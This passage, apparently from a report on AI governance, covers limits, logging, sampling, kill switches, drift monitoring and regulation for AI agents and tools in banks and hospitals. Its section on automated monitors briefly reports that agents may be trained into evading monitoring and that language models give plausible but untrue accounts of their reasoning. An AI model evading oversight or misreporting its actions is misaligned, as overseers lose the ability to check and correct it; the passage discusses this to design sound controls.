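Limits on data access work the same way. A hospital's scheduling agent needs access to free appointments and contact details but not to psychiatric notes, and blocking access to the notes prevents the agent from disclosing them. Morrison Foerster adds that a bank may treat an agent's permissions as part of its "attack surface", the points where an intruder could do harm.

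Transactions need more than one limit. If the bank caps each refund at $200, the total is still unlimited, so it might also cap the agent's hourly payments. The agent normally issues 400 refunds an hour, averaging $60 each, for a total of $24,000. An hourly cap of $30,000 would leave room for a busy afternoon but halt the agent if payments suddenly doubled.

A person should still approve steps that nobody can undo. A bank can usually take back a mistaken refund to its own customer, but it may never recover a transfer to a stranger's account at another bank. Reversing a step also doesn't always undo the harm. A benefits agency can restore a payment that its AI agent stopped by mistake, but the claimant may have lost their home in the meantime. Organisations can make more steps reversible, for example by keeping the old version of every record or holding large transfers for an hour.

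The number of cases that need approval has to stay small. If 2% of the refunds go to a reviewer, the reviewer gets eight an hour and has about seven minutes for each. At 20%, the reviewer has 45 seconds for each and will probably start approving everything.

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) grades human approval by risk for agents that write software in banks. For code that affects functions such as credit approval, a person approves both the plan and the release. For other code that affects customers, a person approves only the release, and low-risk internal tools need only monitoring. Kang estimates that banks would keep 84–97% of the agents' speed, based on a calculation rather than a trial.

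When the right tier is uncertain, Kang recommends the strictest one, whereas Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer on its questionnaire. Kang's default is safer, but the published procedure doesn't fully apply it. The procedure checks for direct contact with customers before it checks for uncertainty, so customer-facing code whose tier is uncertain goes in the middle tier rather than the strictest.

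### Logs and samples

A live log records each action as it happens, including the request, the data the agent read, the amount and the software version. The payment system should write the log, so that the bank doesn't have to rely on the agent's own description of what it did. Reed and colleagues warn that a language model will give a plausible explanation of its reasoning whether or not it is true.

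Firms may have an incentive to monitor their agents very little, because close monitoring produces evidence that a regulator could use against them, and without it they can plead ignorance. A supervisor can weaken this incentive by treating missing logs as a failure in themselves.

Staff can't read the whole log, so they check a sample of completed actions. If a share *p* of the actions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the bank needs:

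n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

| Share of actions that are wrong | Sample needed | Staff time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,498 hours |

If 0.1% of refunds are wrong, the bank has to check about 3,000. If it checks 100 and finds no errors, it has learned very little, because that would happen about 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 40%, like the reviewers in the benefits example, the bank has to check about 7,500.

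Kang's proposal lets an agent's task move to a lighter tier after 20 clean releases in a row, if there have also been no anomalies, reviewers have rejected less than 5% of the agent's work and compliance staff agree. By the same formula, an agent whose releases fail 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of producing 20 clean ones in a row, so such a streak is weak evidence for code that decides who gets a loan.

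The bank can check fewer refunds if it knows which kind are likely to be wrong. Suppose that 0.1% of all refunds are wrong, and that all the wrong ones involve closed accounts, which make up 1% of refunds. The error rate among closed-account refunds is then 10%, and a random sample of 29 of them has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. The bank still needs a random sample of the other refunds, because it may have suspected the wrong group.

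### Alerts and the cost of a late stop

Checking samples finds errors slowly, so the bank also sets alerts for unusual activity. An alert based on the number of refunds is poor at detecting small faults. If refunds arrive independently at an average of 400 an hour, the hourly count has a standard deviation of √400, or 20. An alert set at more than 460 would go off by chance about once a month. A fault that added 20 undeserved refunds an hour would typically continue for more than a day before triggering it. Counting refunds that have no matching charge would reveal many such faults much sooner.

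The bank can estimate what a delay would cost:

loss before a stop = actions per hour × error rate × loss per error × hours to detection

Suppose a software update makes 5% of the bank's 400 refunds per hour wrong, each wrong refund costs $60, and the bank notices after 12 hours. It loses 400 × 0.05 × $60 × 12, or $14,400. The table shows the loss when one or two of these numbers change.

| Situation | Actions per hour | Error rate | Loss per error | Hours | Loss |
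|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | 400 | 5% | $60 | 12 | $14,400 |
| A better alert | 400 | 5% | $60 | 1 | $1,200 |
| A limit on speed | 100 | 5% | $60 | 12 | $3,600 |
| A lower cap on refunds | 400 | 5% | $20 | 12 | $4,800 |
| A small, lasting fault | 400 | 0.1% | $60 | 720 | $17,280 |

The small fault costs the bank the most because it takes the longest to find. If the bank checks 100 random refunds a day, it will almost certainly see an error on the first day of the faulty update. But when only 0.1% of refunds are wrong, it needs 30 days for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Alerts for sudden changes would not help, because this fault causes no sudden change.

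Public bodies can count people affected instead of money. If an agent at a benefits agency updates 500 records an hour and gets 2% wrong, it will make errors in 80 claimants' records in an eight-hour day. If stopping the agent takes time, the organisation should add that time to the hours in the formula.

### Stopping the agent and working without it

A bank should be able to cut off an AI agent's access at the payment system, so that it can stop the agent even if the agent malfunctions. The employee monitoring the agent needs permission to do this without calling a manager first. The bank also has to decide what happens to unfinished work, such as a refund that the agent has promised a customer but not yet paid.

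Arranging a fallback for an agent's work is often harder than arranging a way to stop it. If a refund takes a person six minutes, a bank needs 40 people to replace an agent that issues 400 an hour. If the bank no longer employs those people, the employee on watch will hesitate to stop the agent on a suspicion. A partial stop is easier to use, such as lowering the refund cap to $20 or halting only refunds to closed accounts.

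If a bank switches off its fraud filter, letting all payments through benefits thieves, and blocking them all leaves customers unable to buy food or medicine. The bank might keep a simpler set of rules ready as a backup. A hospital that suspends its record agent needs staff who still know how to enter the data, and a way to find and correct what the agent has already changed. Both should rehearse these shutdowns during normal operation, when a failed rehearsal does little harm.

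EU law will require deployers to suspend some of these systems when they may present a risk. Reed and colleagues note that most of a deployer's duties under Article 26 of the AI Act are duties of care, but they regard this one as absolute. The duty applies to listed high-risk uses from December 2027, but ordinary fraud filters are not on the list.

### What the OCC gave its examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54) introduced a framework on 4 November 2026 for AI in ordinary banking, including credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC prepared it with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

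The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. Two components, human oversight and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each.

| Pillar | Components | An examiner's possible question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which refunds may it issue? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens if it pays the wrong people? |
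| Control | Human oversight, in or on the loop; management of model risk; governance of data; privacy; legal compliance; cybersecurity | What prevents a refund outside the limits? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human oversight (again); performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who watches it, and which executive answers for it? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Has the bank tested the stop and the fallback? |
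| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the limits still work? |

The OCC borrows some ideas from the guidance on ordinary models. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may base how often and how independently it tests an agent on the possible consequences, the rate of change, and reliance on models that a supplier keeps updating. The resilience pillar also covers outside agents that deal with the bank, such as one a customer uses to move money.

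The framework ends with an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank may base the tier on the consequences of failure, the transfer of agency (how far it has handed the decision or action to the system) and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

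| | Agent that drafts internal memos | Agent that issues refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | A colleague may be misled | The bank loses money, or a customer doesn't get a refund |
| Transfer of agency | None, since it only proposes text | High, since it decides and pays |
| Human oversight | The author reads each draft | A person watches, and approves a few cases |
| Reversibility | Easy before anyone uses the memo | Possible in most cases |
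| Place in the tiers | Low | Clearly higher, but below an agent that sends large transfers |

Either agent could move to a different tier. If the loan committee starts relying on the memos to decide who gets credit, it could deny an applicant a loan because of an invented figure, so the drafting agent would belong in a higher tier. The refund agent would move to a lower tier if its cap fell to $20, even if its software stayed the same.

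The OCC's framework for reviewing banks' use of super intelligence doesn't bind banks or hold examiners to fixed standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Examiners may use it, and should adapt their work to the importance of each use of AI and to the bank's size and complexity. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and plans to update the framework regularly.

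Examiners also have limited power to enforce guidance. Like SR 26-2, OCC regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, promise that banks will not be criticised for non-compliance, but the regulations cover all supervisory guidance. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* describes new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. These standards fit poorly with the assurance pillar, which is largely about documentation and testing. An examiner who learns that the bank has never tested its mechanism for stopping the system would have a stronger case after estimating the possible loss.

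Banks will probably still study the framework to prepare for examiners, who already ask about AI in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening (Tolomia, 2026). The framework sensibly ranks systems by their consequences, which directs attention to simple agents that move money. But one bank could check 30 refunds a month and another 3,000, and both would be following the framework.

### Named functions in Thailand

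In the AI guidelines it released on 12 September 2025, the Bank of Thailand named functions that need a person's involvement. Kang lists them as approving credit, opening accounts, and approving deposits, withdrawals or transfers, and describes human participation or oversight as "required". However, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) calls the guidelines voluntary, so the list is better understood as a strong recommendation than a binding rule.

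The phrase "participation or oversight" also leaves banks some choice, since it could mean approving each loan or watching a system that approves them. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers* explains that the degree of oversight should match the risk and impact, especially in functions such as loan approval. For transfers that take seconds, a person on the loop is often the only practical option. Customers should also be told when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to contact staff, according to Mondaq's *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers*.

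A named list is easier to apply than the OCC's tiers. A Thai bank whose agent approves loans knows that a person should be involved, while an American bank has to weigh several factors and has a reason to choose the lower tier. But the list treats a transfer of 50 baht the same as one of 50 million, and it doesn't specify whether a refund counts as a transfer. A supervisor could combine the two approaches by naming the functions that always need some human involvement and using consequences to decide how much.

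### Automated monitors that fail with the agent

A program can check each action when a person can't do so in time. For example, a monitor could compare every refund with the original charge before the refund agent pays, and hold those that look wrong. Reed and colleagues call monitoring combined with guardrails the obvious solution, and it is hard to see an alternative for payments that take seconds. They consider supervision after the event a poor substitute because an agent's behaviour varies so much that it is hard to predict from one breach what it will do next.

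A monitor may fail on the same cases as the agent it checks. Suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and the monitor misses 10% of errors. If the two fail independently, 0.1% of refunds are wrong and go through. But if both use the same language model and misread the same kind of receipt, the monitor might miss 60% of the agent's errors, and 0.6% of refunds would be wrong and go through. A general test of the monitor wouldn't reveal this, because the agent's errors are unusually hard for the monitor to catch.

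Reed and colleagues describe a similar danger across whole markets. Agents at different firms may converge on the same behaviour because they have similar models and training data. Many firms also depend on the same few cloud and model providers, so an outage at one provider could disable both an agent and its monitor, or only the monitor, leaving the agent running. The bank can guard against unmonitored actions by having the payment system refuse the agent's actions whenever the monitor stops responding. Reed and colleagues also warn that training may encourage agents to evade monitoring, which is a further reason to keep the controls outside the agent's reach.

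Errors can also pass from one agent to the next, because one agent's output becomes another's input. The American Banker opinion piece that criticised SR 26-2 for leaving questions unanswered makes this point. It cites a finding by the firm Galileo AI that a single compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. That figure can't be applied to banks in general, because how far errors spread depends on how the agents are connected and what checks lie between them.

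The best protection is a monitor that works differently from the agent. Fixed rules in the payment system can check that a charge exists and that the refund doesn't exceed it, and they aren't prone to a language model's misinterpretations. They can't determine whether a customer deserved the refund, so the bank may need a second model for that, preferably from another provider and with access to the original records instead of the agent's summary. Staff can test both monitors with planted errors and include refunds that the monitors approved in the random samples they review.

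Automated monitors are necessary at this speed, but the bank should set its limits as if the monitors might fail. The hourly cap of $30,000 holds the refund agent's payouts to at most $360,000 in 12 hours, even if every refund is wrong and the monitors miss them all. If the bank can't absorb that loss, it should lower the cap or have someone check the totals more often.

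## Monitoring of performance in use

Performance monitoring means repeatedly measuring a system's results, comparing them with its validation results, and acting when they get worse. Limits and spot checks can catch a single error, such as a wrong refund, but they can miss a loss of accuracy so slow that each output still looks plausible.

### From the log to the person who answers

Monitoring starts with a record of each use. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record called MedLog. It has nine fields: a header (the time and an identifying number), the model and version, the user, the patient or claim concerned, the inputs, the model's internal steps, the outputs, the outcome, and any feedback. MedLog opens a record when the model starts, so it records failed runs too. The hospital can add the outcome once it is known.

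Software then computes a few measures from the records, compares each with a threshold, and alerts a named person when a measure crosses it. An invented hospital with a sepsis warning tool might use this scheme:

| Measure | How often | Alarm | Who answers | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Hourly | Over 5% of temperatures missing | IT staff on duty | 1 hour |
| Alerts per 100 patients | Daily | Double or half the usual number | Patient safety lead | Same day |
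| Alerts that staff open within 30 minutes | Weekly | Under 70% | Ward manager | 1 week |
| Cases of sepsis the tool missed | Monthly | A control chart crosses its limit | Senior doctor and data analyst | 2 working days |
| Accuracy by age, sex and ethnic group | Every six months | A gap too large for chance | AI committee | 2 weeks |

The person who answers an alarm needs the power to act on it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) advises hospitals to settle in advance who can override a device immediately, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can decide it is safe to use again.

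Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in the intensive care unit of Bern's university hospital, on a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Over 114 days, MedLog produced about 224,000 records on 212 patients. Clinicians had reported frequent alarms just after admission, and the records showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. Patients who later deteriorated had about as many of these early alarms as patients who stayed stable. The early alarms therefore gave doctors little information at a time when they were already paying close attention, and the hospital stopped sending them.

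The records also showed that the model's estimate of risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results aged from under 2 hours to over 22, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Nobody at the bedside could see this fault, so staff couldn't report it as they do excessive alarms.

### Three kinds of change

A system's inputs can change, for example when more self-employed people apply for loans or a hospital buys a scanner that produces sharper images. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls this covariate shift. A bank or hospital can detect it within days because this only requires comparing new inputs with old ones.

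The relation between a model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts can change, which is called concept drift. If rents rise sharply, for example, borrowers will default more often than last year's borrowers with the same income and debts. Their applications look the same as before, so a bank can detect the change only by comparing the model's predictions with actual repayments.

Staff can also change how they use a tool. Nurses may start silencing alerts, or loan officers may stop reading the files of applicants who score just under 600. The software is as accurate as before, but patients and applicants get worse decisions. To detect this, the organisation has to log what staff do after each output. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital imaging platform that records clinicians' interactions along with each result, the inputs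 and the model version.

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) cites studies indicating that over 90% of AI models can lose accuracy over time. That is a good reason to monitor, but a hospital can't use the figure to predict how soon its own tool will decline or by how much.

### Measuring a change in inputs

Banks often measure changes in inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). They sort people into bins and compare the share in each bin now (*a*) with the share expected from the validation data (*e*):

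PSI = sum over all bins of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose the invented bank compares this quarter's credit scores with those from its validation.

| Score | Expected share | Share now | (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 10% | 15% | 0.020 |
| 500–599 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 600–699 | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| 700 or more | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.108 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI under 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and anything higher a large one. The bank's result is just inside the moderate range, so an analyst should find out why scores have fallen.

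The PSI has several limits. It doesn't show whether applicants became riskier or safer, because it would also be 0.108 if the two columns of shares were swapped. It can't be calculated if a bin is empty, because the formula would divide by zero or take the logarithm of zero. Small samples produce false alarms. With ten equal bins and only 100 applicants, the PSI would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. It also examines one variable at a time, so it would miss a large rise in the share of young high earners if the overall shares of young applicants and high earners stayed the same.

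Most importantly, the PSI doesn't measure accuracy. The score may work just as well after the applicant population changes, or it may fail even though the population looks exactly the same.

### Calibration and control charts

Once outcomes are available, the bank can repeat the validator's comparison of predicted and actual defaults. This tests calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as the model predicts. A model can lose its calibration and still rank people well. If a recession doubles every borrower's risk, for example, safer borrowers still score higher than riskier ones, so the score's area under the curve barely changes. But borrowers in a band with a predicted default rate of 4% now default at a rate of 8%, and applicants who just reach the bank's passing score of 600 are twice as risky as the bank intended.

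Results also vary by chance. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic system whose area under the curve was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. Someone who saw only the worst weeks might have switched the system off.

A control chart helps to separate a lasting change from chance. One kind, the cumulative sum chart or CUSUM, adds up small deviations from month to month. Suppose a large hospital has 40 sepsis cases a month and its tool normally catches 90% of them, so it misses 4. The hospital wants to know if the tool starts missing 8. It takes the midpoint, 6, and calculates each month:

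new sum = previous sum + missed cases − 6, or zero if the result is negative

The hospital investigates when the sum reaches 5.

| Month | Missed cases | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 0 |
| February | 3 | 0 |
| March | 5 | 0 |
| April | 8 | 2 |
| May | 7 | 3 |
| June | 9 | 6 (alarm) |

No single month here is extreme, so a simpler chart that signals only when a month is more than three standard deviations above normal would not have raised an alarm. It would have needed 10 missed cases in one month. With these settings, a tool that kept working normally would set off a false alarm about once in 24 years. The hospital could lower the limit to find faults sooner, but it would then investigate more false alarms.

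### How many patients it takes

A hospital with few cases may wait a long time for enough evidence. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of true cases it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. If 2% of patients have the condition, the hospital has to follow 69 ÷ 0.02 = 3,450 patients. The table shows how long that takes at two invented hospitals.

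| What the hospital wants to detect | Patients needed | At 2,000 patients a month | At 200 patients a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fall from 90% to 80% | 3,450 | Under 2 months | 17 months |
| The same fall in a group that makes up 10% of patients | 34,500 | 17 months | Over 14 years |
| A fall from 90% to 85% | 12,650 | 6 months | Over 5 years |

The small hospital will probably replace the tool before learning whether it works for a minority of its patients. Testing every month to save time makes false alarms more likely. Twelve separate tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one in a year.

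A small hospital could accept a 20% risk of a false alarm, which reduces the number of confirmed cases it needs from 69 to 35. It could also monitor inputs and alert rates, which can be done without confirmed cases but doesn't measure accuracy. Its best option is usually to pool data with other hospitals. Ten hospitals of its size would together see 3,450 patients in under two months. But pooling can hide a fault at one site. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at one of the ten, the average falls only to 89%. Pooling works best for finding faults in the product itself, so each hospital still has to check for local problems, such as a broken data feed.

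### When outcomes arrive late

A bank that counts defaults within 12 months of a loan has to wait a year for each result. Suppose it makes 1,000 loans a month and the default rate rises from 4% to 6% for loans made from January. By the following January, the bank has made 12,000 of these loans and can expect 240 extra defaults.

The bank could instead count borrowers who are behind on payments after three months. It would have made only 3,000 loans before the first warning, with about 60 extra defaults to come. But early arrears don't always lead to default. A borrower like Marta might miss a payment in January and catch up in March. If the bank tightens its lending whenever early arrears rise, it will refuse more people with irregular incomes who would have repaid.

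The bank should also compare loans at the same age, such as this year's and last year's loans three months after they were issued. If it divides all defaults by all loans, rapid growth will make the score look better, because many of the loans will be too new to have defaulted.

Some statistical methods estimate accuracy before any outcomes arrive, by assuming that people with given characteristics still default as often as they used to. These methods can show the effect of a new mix of applicants with little effort, but that assumption prevents them from detecting concept drift.

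### When outcomes are known only for some people

A bank has no repayment records for applicants it refuses, so it could refuse too many self-employed people for years while its figures on accepted borrowers looked excellent.

Hospitals have a similar problem because they confirm a diagnosis only in patients they test. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the tool flags 60 of them. Staff test everyone it flags and confirm all 60 cases, but they find only 10 of the other 40. The hospital's records then show 70 cases, of which the tool caught 60, so its sensitivity appears to be 86% when it is really 60%. In Bern, Noori and colleagues found that laboratory testing increased after the model's alerts, so a model can affect which patients are tested and therefore the data used to evaluate it.

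The most reliable remedy is still to lend to a random sample of refused applicants, and the bank can estimate the cost. Suppose it refuses 400 applicants a month and starts lending to 5% of them, which adds up to 240 loans in a year. If 15% default and each default costs €4,000, the bank loses €144,000 and knows the group's default rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. The 36 people who default also end up with debts they can't pay, so the bank should keep these loans small and leave out applicants who clearly can't afford them.

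The bank could look up how refused applicants repaid other lenders, which is cheaper but only covers people another lender accepted. It could also give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the refused ones. This costs almost nothing, but it fails if the bank has accepted hardly anyone like Marta, or if officers approved people because of something the records don't show.

A benefits agency that investigates only the claims its software flags learns nothing about fraud among the rest. Investigating randomly chosen claims would provide that information, but most of those investigations would burden honest claimants. The agency can reduce the burden by checking records it already holds before it contacts anyone.

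### When a warning changes the outcome

A correct warning can look false in the records if staff act on it and prevent the harm. Suppose a hospital tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff respond quickly and prevent half of those cases. The records then show that 20 of the 100 patients deteriorated, so the alerts appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. If staff began to ignore the alerts, the figure would rise to 40% and the tool would appear to have improved.

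If the provider retrains the model on these records without accounting for treatment, the model may learn to classify patients who were saved as not at risk.

Hospitals have several ways around the problem:

- **Review by doctors.** Doctors read a sample of records and judge whether each patient was already deteriorating when the alert came. This takes expensive time, and a doctor who knows about the alert may be more inclined to see a deterioration.
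- **Withheld alerts.** The hospital hides a random share of alerts and sees what happens. If it raises 2,000 alerts a year and hides 5%, then in this example 40 of the 100 patients without alerts would deteriorate, and alerts would have saved 20 of them.
- **Comparison around the threshold.** If the tool alerts at a risk of 30%, patients at 29% and 31% are nearly alike except for the alert. No one loses an alert they would otherwise have had, but the hospital needs many patients close to the threshold and learns little about those at highest risk.
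- **Results of care.** The hospital tracks the time to treatment or the number of deaths. These matter most to patients, but staffing, new drugs and the season affect them too.

A hospital can hardly justify withholding alerts that it believes save lives, but for a low-stakes tool the method does little harm and gives clear answers. Noori and colleagues also logged a model that predicts whether patients will attend their appointments, and found that it became less accurate during severe weather. A clinic that uses such predictions to decide whom to telephone could skip the calls for a random few patients and lose only some appointments.

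### Monitoring generative systems

A discharge letter has no single correct version, so a hospital needs people to grade generated letters rather than compare them with an outcome. Experts who grade 300 letters a month at five minutes each would spend 25 hours on it. If 2% of letters had serious errors, they would find about 6 a month. If that rate doubled, they would find about 12, which is just enough to distinguish the increase from chance variation.

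The hospital should count serious errors separately from average quality, because one letter with the wrong dose hardly changes an average over 300 letters. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and related clinical tasks, and found that good average quality could coexist with serious errors and a lot of checking work.

The share of drafts that staff edit is easier to collect, but it falls both when the drafts improve and when staff stop reading them. A reviewer's override rate has the same weakness.

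*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) points out that clinicians and the public adapt their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model, so test questions written before launch gradually stop resembling real use. A hospital can sample real requests every month to track how use changes, and rerun a fixed set of questions every day to check whether the supplier has changed the model.

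Language models can grade far more letters than experts can. In September 2026, the FDA gave Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a method in which several language models jointly grade AI-generated radiology reports as a jury, covering one million examinations (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). The jury can outvote a random mistake by one model, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the models share.

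The grader's own errors also distort the results. Suppose a hospital generates 5,000 letters a month, 100 of them with a serious error. An automated grader catches 80% of the bad letters and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 80 bad letters and 245 good ones, or 6.5% of the total. If the number of bad letters doubles to 200, the share it flags only rises to 8%. The hospital can correct for this if it knows how well the grader works:

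true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the first month this gives (6.5% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 2%, which is right. But if the supplier updates the grader and it starts flagging 7% of good letters, the share flagged rises to about 8.5%, and the hospital will conclude that errors have more than doubled even though the letters haven't changed. Automated grading reduces experts' work, but they still have to regrade a random sample of both flagged and unflagged letters, especially after an update.

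Language models can help monitor predictive tools too. The multi-agent framework used several of them to compare a triage tool's results with radiologists' final reports, because radiologists often resist checking AI results as they work. This provides outcome data with little extra work, but a radiologist who saw the tool's result may have repeated its mistake in the report.

### How many hospitals monitor their systems

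Most guidance recommends monitoring, and 16 of the 19 governance frameworks reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* emphasised it. Estimates of how many hospitals do it depend on what is counted. Healthcare Dive cites a federal report in which 79% of hospitals with predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated or monitored it after installation. The figure was 53% in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which counted only hospitals that monitored most or all of their predictive models. The review that described the COVID-19 system gives 58% for 2024 and adds that most of these hospitals had no continuous detection of drift.

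These figures are self-reported too, and interviews suggest that the monitoring is often basic. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a chief medical informatics officer at a large academic centre recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The centre then began checking its models once a year, which could leave a fault in place for up to twelve months. Another doctor described comparing a tool's overall performance, at some later point, with the published figures.

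*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that ten of the radiologists interviewed were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. Among the others, comparing AI results with radiology reports by hand was fairly common.

Generative AI has spread through hospitals faster than monitoring and testing. Everson and colleagues found that in 2024, 28% of the hospitals that neither monitored most of their predictive models nor tested most of them for accuracy or bias were already using generative AI in their records system. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that by 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in some form, more than double the previous year's rate.

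The evidence is thinner for public agencies. The Netherlands Court of Audit's check of nine algorithms can't show how many agencies have a monitoring programme.

### What the FDA and the industry want

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that makers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The questions covered measures, methods, data sources, triggers for closer review, users' behaviour and practical obstacles. The agency accepted comments until 1 December 2025 and stressed that the document was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

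Device makers replied that the existing rules were enough. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that two trade associations, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, and the endoscope maker Olympus pointed to the quality management systems that the FDA already requires. Under these, a maker has to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, describes how the FDA can also order the maker of a particular device to collect data after sale. Paragon wants closer inspection of devices whose output has given objective cause for concern.

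The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* suggests that the FDA could require more of device makers, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's risk.

The makers are right that the FDA doesn't need a separate legal framework to demand monitoring. But a quality system that relies on complaints will miss a silent fault like the one in Bern. Waiting for objective concerns has the same weakness, because such concerns arise only once someone has measured performance. The FDA could keep the existing framework and still specify which outcomes a maker must collect and how large a fall in performance it must be able to detect. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency plans to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year.

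### The ECRI contract

The FDA has also started to pay for monitoring. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work in November as helping to develop a way to evaluate devices over time, and said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part. He gave no timetable or contract value, Health Data Management reported.

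*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of US hospitals will advise on the project and that ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use. The public will be able to see the results on interactive dashboards, but not soon, because ECRI will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027.

Pooled data could give small hospitals evidence they could not collect alone, but the project's value will depend on which hospitals join. If most are large academic centres that already monitor their tools, the results may be of little use to a rural hospital with older equipment and fewer staff. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* also warns that separate data systems may limit monitoring across organisations, and that sharing health data raises privacy problems.

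### Article 72 of the AI Act

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up monitoring in proportion to the risks and to include a plan for it in the technical documentation. They must actively collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. Where relevant, they must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. Makers of medical devices can build this into the monitoring that device law already requires.

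The monitoring duty in Article 72 will take practical effect with the Act's other postponed high-risk requirements. It requires providers to do more than wait for complaints, but it doesn't specify how large a fall in accuracy they must be able to detect or how quickly.

The provider also depends on its customers for data, and data protection law limits what they may share. Marta's bank could send the software firm monthly repayment totals for each score band and type of employment instead of individual files. The firm could use these totals to check calibration for self-employed borrowers, as long as the bank had lent to enough of them.

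## Control of changes, suspension and retirement

When monitoring shows that a system has become less accurate, the usual remedy is to change it, but this creates a new version that nobody has approved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns hospitals not to assume that the evidence for one version of a model supports a modified one.

### What makes a new version

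A system can change even if its model stays the same. Suppose the invented bank raises its passing score from 600 to 620. About 35% of its applicants score between 600 and 699. If they are spread evenly across that range, loan officers now see 52 files per 100 applications instead of 45, so they have less time for each. Or suppose a hospital adds "keep it under one page" to the prompt that produces its discharge letters. The model may start leaving out warnings about side effects.

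A bank or hospital should give the whole system one version number, including the model, thresholds, prompts and data-preparation software, and issue a new number when any of these changes. The amount of testing can depend on the change. A bank can test a new passing score on last year's applications in an afternoon, but a retrained model needs a full validation.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

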